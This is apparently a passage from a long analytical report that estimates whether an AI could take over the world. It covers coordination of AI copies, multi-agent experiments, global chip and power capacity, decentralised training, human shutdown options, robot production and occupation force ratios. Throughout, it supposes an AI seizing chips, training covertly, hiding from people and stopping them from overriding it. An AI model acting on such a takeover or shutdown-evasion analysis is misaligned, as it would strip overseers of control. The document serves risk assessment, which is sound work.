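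The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about whole economies in 1945. He argued that no central planner could gather all the useful knowledge in an economy, because much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a ship that is about to sail half empty. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig replied in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this argument. AI can turn know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into data, and it can process far more data than any human planner, so central control may become more efficient.

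They may well be right about know-how, but fresh observations are harder to centralise. A billion cameras producing 5 million bits per second each would fill 50,000 links that each carry 100 billion bits per second. Local copies would have to summarise what they saw, and the centre wouldn't learn what the summaries left out.

Some people think any central AI faces a dilemma. If it lets its copies learn and adapt, they may start pursuing aims that conflict with its own. But if it forbids them to keep long-term memories or change their plans, they'll do their jobs less well, just as army units that must ask permission for every move tend to fight less effectively. An AI might accept that loss if it thought losing control would be worse. But until it had beaten its rivals, it would be competing with systems without that handicap.

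For language models in 2026, the dilemma is milder than it sounds. A copy's parameters normally stay the same while it works, and what it learns is stored in its context and notes. The centre can delete both and start the copy afresh, at least while the two are in contact. The dilemma would be more serious if they were separated for years.

The feedback limit applies to rebellion too. If some copies adopt an aim that the centre rejects and win over others, their number grows like any other runaway process. If it doubled every minute, the centre would have to notice and respond within about 87 seconds. Signals would take at most 0.2 seconds of that, so the outcome would depend on how quickly the centre could tell disloyal copies from loyal ones.

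### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have tested whether several agents do better than one. The agents had no long-distance delay between them, so any failures came from how they were organised rather than from physical limits.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate inquiries, teams with a coordinator raised the average score by 81%, from 0.35 to 0.63. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Over all tasks and types of team, the average difference was close to zero.

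Teams also produced more tokens than a single agent, 58% more when their members worked separately and 285% more when they had a coordinator. The researchers estimated the extra work that coordination failures caused, and by that measure errors multiplied 17-fold among separate agents and about fourfold under a coordinator. The teams' failure rates were only 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, so the 17-fold figure does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks.

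The fixed budget limits what the study can show about a takeover. The study tested whether to split a given amount of thinking among several agents, but an AI that had seized more chips would add copies and do more thinking in total. The extra copies would still help little on tasks in which each step has to wait for the one before it.

A team can also neglect an aim that every member shares. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The researchers compared a single copy of Claude Mythos Preview with a team of nine copies, one manager and eight programmers.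 The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single copy's. On a second task, a news recommender that was meant to avoid misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower, so a team's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

The programmers in the sepsis team kept to their own parts of the program. They tested the whole less often than a single agent did, and when they found a problem they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis across models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. A worldwide AI would probably also need to make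 particular copies responsible for the aims that no local copy would look after.

Leadership also helped in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, where the agents' users wanted different things. In one, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. A single Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and teams whose members could not achieved 7%. As the teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. Because the users' goals differed, this experiment is more like many AIs with different owners than copies of one AI.

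More communication between agents did not always improve results. In a simulated clinic, 17 to 52 agents shared a calendar and a set of patient notes. Teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients properly in 81% of cases when they had only these shared records, but in 70% when they could also message each other. With clearer instructions, the teams that could send messages reached 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent. Good shared records and clear instructions apparently replaced much of the messaging, which could make it easier to coordinate copies across an ocean.

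### From nine copies to a million

None of these teams had more than a few dozen members, so their best size is weak evidence about larger groups. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. That number could be quite different with other models and other work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, and all the resulting games were bad. As the swarms grew, the share of contributions that two older models merged into the common program fell sharply. Newer models merged most of theirs, though some did so mainly because their agents avoided editing each other's files.

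Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many multi-agent systems depend on elaborate prompts and that this is unlikely to last. If later agents are trained to work together, experiments with agents that lacked this training understate what later ones could do.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest collaboration of AI agents for which figures exist. The agents solved a question about fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. At GPT-6 Astra's speed of 66 tokens a second, one agent would need 12 minutes to write that much. Spreading the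 agents over the whole Earth would hardly have slowed the work, since it would have added only 0.2 seconds per message.

However, OpenAI's staff did part of the organising. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems and passed the most useful findings between groups. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a computer can check a finished proof and nobody is trying to stop the work. The result shows that ten thousand agents can work on one problem with little communication, but not that they could run a country against resistance.

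A million copies of an AI could not all talk to each other, since they would form 500 billion pairs. A hierarchy in which each supervisor directs ten copies would need only six steps to reach a million workers. It would have about 111,000 supervisors, or one for every nine workers, and that ratio stays the same however large the hierarchy gets. This supports Dai's view that an organisation of AIs could grow very large without being overwhelmed by the work of supervision.

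The number of levels causes more problems than the number of supervisors. A signal needs at most 0.6 seconds to pass down six steps, but if each level reasoned for 265 seconds before passing an order on, the order would take about 27 minutes to arrive. If each step garbled 1% of orders, about 6% of the copies would receive a wrong one. The centre could avoid both problems by sending the same order directly to every copy.

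Reports from below have no such shortcut. A million reports of 100 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, which would take one copy more than two weeks to write out at 66 tokens a second and is far more than current models can hold in context. Each level therefore has to condense what it receives, and an unusual observation may be lost on the way up. The centre can still set goals and budgets and replace disobedient copies despite such losses, but if a plan depends on the centre spotting a single odd report within minutes, the lowest level needs a reliable way to pick out that report.

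## Check where the AI could run: sites, chips and electricity

A hierarchy of a million copies needs chips and electricity. Claim 1 has a deadline of days, so the AI could use only the chips and power supplies already installed. Even xAI, which built unusually fast, needed 122 days to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

### The world's stock of AI chips

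Chips differ a lot in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running, since chips start running about three months after they are sold.

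Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that pace through 2026, about 50 million H100-equivalents would have been sold by the end of the year, and about 40 million would be running.

Electricity gives a rough check on that figure. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 GW. Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing. If the rest needs as much power for the same computing, the world total is about 34 GW for computing equipment, or 44 GW with overheads. At the efficiency of the largest site, 34 GW would run 40 million H100-equivalents.

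The close agreement is partly luck. Epoch's 90% interval for its coverage runs from 30% to 79%, so the world's IT power could be anywhere from 20 to 52 GW. Older chips also need more electricity for the same work. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because machines stand idle or undergo maintenance.

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at only around 1.5% of the world's electricity use.

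### Sites, owners and countries

The five largest sites on Epoch's list are all in the United States:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1.48 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 0.82 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.02 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 |

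Epoch works out most of these figures from building permits, company statements and satellite photographs of cooling equipment. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site.

The five sites together have about 12% of the 40 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has less than 4%. So no single site is indispensable, though the largest are growing fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which tops its list of planned capacity, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

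Ownership of AI computing is much more concentrated than its location. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

The companies that develop the leading models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch's site list shows Anthropic using six American sites, which belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack.

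A leading developer's AI would therefore start with at most about a tenth of the world's running chips, which it would share with the developer's research and training. It would already be running at several sites, which would help if one lost power. But both the developer and its landlords can switch off the machines.

AI computing is even more concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. One of China's largest data centres, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and runs on 170 MW. It has about 5% of the computing power of Colossus 2 and uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of computing.

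Epoch's list of 99 sites leaves out many smaller ones, especially those below 100 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions a separate database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. Many of these could hold a large model. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs 13 chips for its parameters and a few more for its working data. Copies on the same machines can share one set of parameters, so each extra copy needs much less memory than the first.

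### Copies per gigawatt

To get from electricity to copies, divide:

**number of copies = IT power / power per copy**

Binder, whose calculations of industrial growth came up earlier, assumes that a server drawing 12 kW can replace about 100 workers. That is 120 W per worker, so a gigawatt of IT power could replace about 8 million workers. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling, which adds 20–40% to the servers' demand, the number falls to 6–7 million.

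| Computing | IT power | Copies at 120 W |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.25 GW | 10 million |
| The 99 sites on Epoch's list | 15.7 GW | 130 million |
| The world, roughly | 34 GW | 280 million |

These figures assume that every chip runs copies of the same AI at full load. They also assume that replacing one worker takes one copy, which overstates the number needed. A person who works 40 hours a week is at work less than a quarter of the time, so a server running 24 copies at human speed day and night could replace 100 such people.

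The number also depends on software. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. By that measure, the same amount of raw computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Most of that capacity is in use, however. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) concluded that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. An AI that wanted to run ten million copies of itself for its own purposes would have to take chips from paying customers, some of whom would complain within hours. It might avoid this by getting the customers' own agents to do the work, but it would then have to influence those agents without anyone noticing.

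### Comparison with the brain

Binder's 120 W is an assumption about how much work a server can do. Another approach starts from the computing power of a human brain, which is very uncertain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found that estimates from the brain's known mechanisms mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a gigawatt of IT power buys about 2.3 × 10^21 operations per second, which gives:

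| Operations per second for one mind | Minds per gigawatt | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 230 million | 4 W |
| 10^14 | 23 million | 43 W |
| 10^15 | 2.3 million | 430 W |
| 10^16 | 230,000 | 4.3 kW |
| 10^17 | 23,000 | 43 kW |

On these chips, Binder's 120 W corresponds to about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, a little below the middle of the range. The table assumes the chips run at peak speed. Real programs often reach only a third of that speed or less, which would reduce every number of minds in the table to a third or less.

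The number of copies an AI could run during a takeover depends heavily on how much power each one needs. A million copies would need 4 MW at 4 W each, which a single site could supply, but 43 GW of IT power at 43 kW each, which is more than the world's AI data centres can probably supply. Anyone who gives a single figure for the number of copies should therefore say where it comes from.

The brain runs on about 20 W, so a gigawatt could power 50 million brains. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, it is about 20 times as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2, but if it does only 10^13, the chips are five times as efficient as the brain.

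Today's models give some direct evidence, since they do useful work without imitating a brain. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If the answer is 300 words long, a person would need about two minutes to say it, and 0.6 watt-hours over two minutes is 18 W, almost the same as a brain uses. Agents that reason at length before they act use substantially more, so 18 W is probably near the low end for a copy that could run a ministry.

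Physics allows chips that use far less energy than those at Colossus 2. The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The chips at Colossus 2 and the equipment around them use about 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, they would be using about 150,000 times the minimum energy. With hardware that worked at the limit, a mind that needed 10^15 of these operations per second could run on 3 milliwatts. The limit doesn't restrict any scenario set in the next few years, because the AI would have to use chips that people already know how to make.

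### Training at several sites

Copies of an AI can work at many sites with little communication. To improve its own parameters, though, the AI has to train, and training across several sites requires sending far more data between them than the copies need to exchange while working.

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds all the model's parameters and processes its own share of a batch of training data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter so the model does better on that data. The sites average their gradients, make the same adjustment and start on the next batch. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

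For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 16 trillion bits:

| Link | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 Tbit/s | 16 seconds |
| 200 Tbit/s, the whole capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA | 0.08 seconds |

A signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth adds only 0.2 seconds. Bandwidth therefore limits training across continents more than signal delay does on any link below about 80 Tbit/s, and almost any link an AI could obtain is slower than that.

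A company with enough money could buy the bandwidth to train one model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to an existing gas power plant with spare capacity. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train for 100 days, in 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join the sites, and each link would carry 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

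Each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, of which only 24 are signal delay and nearly all the rest are spent sending the data onto the fibre. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build. Nobody has built it, and Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they need about 10 GW. The design shows that a well-funded owner with months to lay cable could train at distant sites almost as fast as at one. For an AI working secretly over borrowed connections, each exchange would take 53 minutes, so the 1.8 million exchanges would take 180 years.

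DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needs much less bandwidth because the sites rarely exchange data. Each site trains alone for up to 500 steps, then subtracts its new parameters from those it started with and sends the difference. The average of these differences serves as a gradient for one larger update to the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. Later versions send the differences in portions, at 4 bits per parameter, while training continues.

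If each step takes five seconds, 500 steps take 42 minutes. Sending a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes 13 minutes at 5 Gbit/s. The exchange can run in the background, so this connection is fast enough, although it would be far too slow for ordinary data parallelism.

When training is split across sites, the model learns a bit less from the same amount of computing, and the shortfall grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight is like dividing the computing by 1.5. Epoch extends the trend to 10,000 sites and gets the equivalent of dividing it by six, though nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many sites.

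In April 2026 Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program, called the syncer, that collects updates from the sites but waits for only a minimum number of them. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site catches up when it returns. The sites don't always hold exactly the same parameters, so in terms of the CAP theorem the method gives up consistency to gain availability.

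In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With conventional training, in which every failure stops the whole run, the chips spent only 27% of their time on useful work. A better conventional method, which regroups the working chips after each failure, raised this to 58%. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised it to 88%, a large gain even over the better conventional method, which is the fairer comparison. In a real test with smaller models, training in independent groups gave an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training.

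In a takeover scenario, losing a site would no longer stop such a run. The syncer remains a weak point, because without it the sites would keep training but their copies of the model would diverge. The result doesn't yet show that the method works at the scale of the leading models, because the 12-billion-parameter model is about 80 times smaller than a trillion-parameter one.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) tests how good the connection has to be by simulating four sites that train one model through a hub over long-distance fibre. Five bits per parameter were enough on a small task, so a link could carry three times as many updates as with 16 bits. At five bits, the 53-minute exchange would take about 17 minutes. Telecom engineers usually design such links to work 99.999% of the time, but the simulated training tolerated missing 2% of the exchanges.

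When each site missed 21% to 25% of the exchanges, the model's final error was 7% higher if the outages were short and 16% higher if they were long. Cutting cables from time to time would therefore slow such training rather than stop it. But Reddy's task used a network of only 22,000 parameters, and the one language model he trained from scratch was small and far from fully trained. The few bits that encode the scale factors, each of which applies to a block of 32 numbers, also have to arrive intact. An error rate of one in a million in those bits ended the language model's run.

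Training on volunteers' computers over the ordinary internet is much harder. Home connections upload at about 60 Mbit/s. Epoch calculates that at that speed, ordinary data parallelism would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. With methods like DiLoCo, several start-ups have trained models of 8 to 40 billion parameters over the internet. At the end of 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading companies' runs. The computing used in the start-ups' runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leaders, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

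Epoch considers the bandwidth problem largely solvable and expects the shortage of volunteers' chips to be the main limit on training over the internet. It estimates that such training could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the sizes of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and the Bitcoin network.

### The latency wall

Older arguments about distance and training sometimes cite a "latency wall". In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculated that no training run of three months could use more than about 2 × 10^31 operations, however many chips it had. A larger model needs more training steps, the steps have to follow one another, and in each step the chips must exchange results several times per layer. The number of parameters *P* can then be at most:

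**P = t × b / (80 × L × h)**

Here *t* is the length of the run, *b* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers and *h* the time for one message between chips. The 80 is 20 training tokens per parameter times four exchanges per layer in each step. For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 millionths of a second per message, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters.

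Epoch expected larger batches to be the most likely way past this limit, and its later 10-gigawatt design uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That would raise the limit on *P* 275-fold if the other quantities stayed the same. The calculation also concerns messages between neighbouring chips in one building, so it doesn't estimate how far apart data centres can be.

### Can people cut it off?

Because AI computing is concentrated, some writers conclude that people could easily shut down a dangerous system. Others think people will lose this ability as models are trained and run at many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, take both views seriously. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors work together without a coordinator.

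The concentration of computing gives people real means of controlling an AI. A gigawatt site is visible from space, and its power arrives through a few substations. A handful of companies own most of the chips, and one government has authority over about 72% of them. Kryś and colleagues add that even models whose parameters anyone can download need specialised hardware to run in large numbers.

But a government would have to know which machines to switch off. If it couldn't tell, it might have to shut down most of the AI services on its territory, on which a large part of the economy depends. At Binder's figure of 120 W per copy, a million copies need only 120 MW, about a third of one per cent of the world's IT power. To keep the AI below a million copies just by switching off chips, people would have to switch off more than 99.6% of them. If each copy needed 43 kW instead, shutting down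 a quarter of the world's AI computing would probably be enough. So the strength of the argument from concentration depends heavily on how much power each copy needs, which nobody knows to within a factor of 10,000.

Concentrated chip ownership could also help the AI. If five companies control most of the chips, an AI that took over the management systems at one or two of them would gain millions of chips at once. The same number of chips spread among ten thousand owners would be harder to monitor, but also harder for an AI to take over.

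Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised networks to make shutdown harder, because a network without a coordinator has no obvious place to intervene. They also say that the new methods change where people can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. The largest internet training network that Epoch found at the end of 2025 was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre.

That handicap affects training much more than running. Copies that already have the abilities they need lose almost nothing by being far apart, so an AI driven out of the large data centres could keep running on scattered machines, but with fewer copies. It would have trouble improving, while whoever still had the large sites could keep training rival systems. Hiding from those people would not be enough to meet Claim 1, which requires the AI to stop them from overriding it.

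## Count the machines and people that would carry out its orders

To keep people from overriding it, an AI needs actuators. Anyone checking a scenario can estimate how many it would have and compare the result with what its plan requires:

**usable actuators = number in existence × share able to do the task × share that would follow the AI's orders**

The first two factors are usually the small ones for robots, and the third is for people. Most of the world's eight billion people could open a valve or guard a door, but few would knowingly do so to help an AI take over the world.

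### Robots made in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière worked out how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

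Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and many of the arms are in car and electronics factories, so neither type could do much outside its present job. The number of humanoids has grown fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity rather than useful work. If the trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure Denain and Rivière consider highly speculative. They put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which companies buy to inspect and guard sites. Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

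Shipments of humanoid robots have kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for the whole year, about 3.1 times as many as in 2025. At that rate, shipments double in just over seven months. A Russian news report, Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), gives the firm's later count of more than 38,000 by the end of September, so the projection looks likely to be met.

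Other counts differ widely. TechNode (2026) reported that about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, over 97% of them from Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that attributes twice that number to China alone. The sources may define "humanoid" differently, for instance by including or excluding two-armed machines on wheels. Even the highest count would mean only about 100,000 humanoids a year.

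Few of these robots do work that would help an AI govern. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

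### How fast production could rise

Robot output would grow faster if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, because buyers would want as many as they could get. To estimate how much faster, Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly output of other products grew when a war created sudden demand. The table gives the factor by which annual output grew each year. FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an on-board camera.

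| Case | Before | After | Speed-up in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

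Denain and Rivière use a speed-up factor of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that leaves out the largest and smallest jumps. At that rate, output would double every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

Wartime production may overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have a stronger motive to expand. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products. Even so, the United States needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

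The first delay would be building or converting factories. Tesla's plant in Shanghai produced trial cars eight months after construction began, although 10 to 12 months is more usual in China. In the United States, a company can shorten the wait by converting an existing car factory, which takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers are small for the car industry, so an AI with plenty of money could probably find the workers, but it could do much less to shorten construction.

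The scarcest components are precision reducers, gearboxes between a motor and a joint that trade speed for force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In the fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière assume, six are planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and four are cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Either supply would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a humanoid.

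Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would become scarce at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not run short even at many times the present output. Reducers would run short sooner if the robots had dexterous hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 motor-driven joints per hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. But better software sometimes makes up for simple grippers, and much warehouse work doesn't need dexterous hands.

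Makers can expand reducer production fairly easily because it needs no clean rooms and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. They then combine the limits and ask what annual rate the world could reach by the end of 2030 if such a surge began at the end of 2027.

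| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million or more |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These figures depend heavily on the surge. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts that makers will ship just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure in the table.

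The study also assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It largely sets aside robots that build more robots, which would matter only once many capable robots were at work. A very capable AI might plan the expansion better than people would, but for the first few years it would still get its robots from factories staffed by people.

### Robots compared with an occupying force

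By a common rule of thumb, restoring order in a hostile or lawless country takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The rule goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which compares the numbers of soldiers and police that governments used in past operations. The last column of the table shows each ratio applied to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Case | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio worldwide |
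|---|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Police in the United States | 2.3 | 19 million |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 | 47 million |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 164 million |

At the 2026 rate of about 50,000 humanoids a year, building 164 million of them would take more than 3,000 years. At 10 million a year, it would take 16 years. If output kept tripling every year, the total would pass 164 million in 2033, but by then factories would have to make more humanoids each year than the world now makes cars. A robot that worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, could cover the shifts of three or four people, so about 47 million robots would be enough if they did the job as well as people.

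An AI therefore couldn't police a hostile world with humanoids before the 2030s, unless it found a much faster way to make them. It might still be able to take control, because the ratio is a poor measure of what a takeover needs.

Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and some of the campaigns did not succeed. The ratio also depends on the ruler's goal. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* argues that protecting and controlling a population takes more troops than hunting insurgents. It also concludes that foreign forces that tried to win people over needed fewer troops than those that relied on coercion. So an AI could not count on needing fewer robots just because it was willing to be brutal.

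Drones change the ratio because much of a security force's work is watching. Manufacturers made about a thousand times as many drones as humanoids in 2025, and by the end of 2030 they could plausibly make more drones a year than the 164 million personnel the rule requires. One operator, or one copy of an AI, could monitor video from many of them at once. But a small drone can fly for only about half an hour on a charge, so keeping one constantly over one place takes several. Drones also can't search a house, guard prisoners or keep a water works running. They could help an AI defeat an army or frighten a city, but the AI would still need people or other machines to run the territory afterwards.

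Rulers also seldom bring their whole security force with them. About two-thirds of the full-time force in Malaya were police and special constables rather than regular soldiers. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, the United Nations sent 3,600 police to supervise about 60,000 local ones, or one for every 17. But supervising a police force doesn't guarantee control of it, and Quinlivan notes that the UN mission had no plausible means of coercing the armed factions.

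The world's armed forces have roughly 27 million active members, and its police forces are probably about as large. Together that is about 50 million people, or 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, who already have weapons, training, vehicles and a chain of command. An AI that gained control of the governments that command them would have most of what it needed for Claim 2 without building any robots.

Claim 1 could require even fewer machines and people, since the AI only has to stop people from overriding it. Stationing 1,000 guards at each of the 99 large data centres on Epoch AI's list would take about 100,000 people, fewer than many countries employ as police. But guards can't stop a missile, or an engineer who cuts the power at a distant substation.

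### What one faulty update did

Within days, an AI could command far more computers than robots. The best-measured case of software disabling many computers at once was an accident.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. Machines that installed it crashed, and crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million computers by then, or about 1,800 a second. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

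Undoing the damage took much longer. Many computers crashed before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Some also needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected systems were running again six days later. If each repair had taken 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million computers would have taken one person about 1,000 years of full-time work. Thousands of organisations made the repairs in days because each had its own staff on site.

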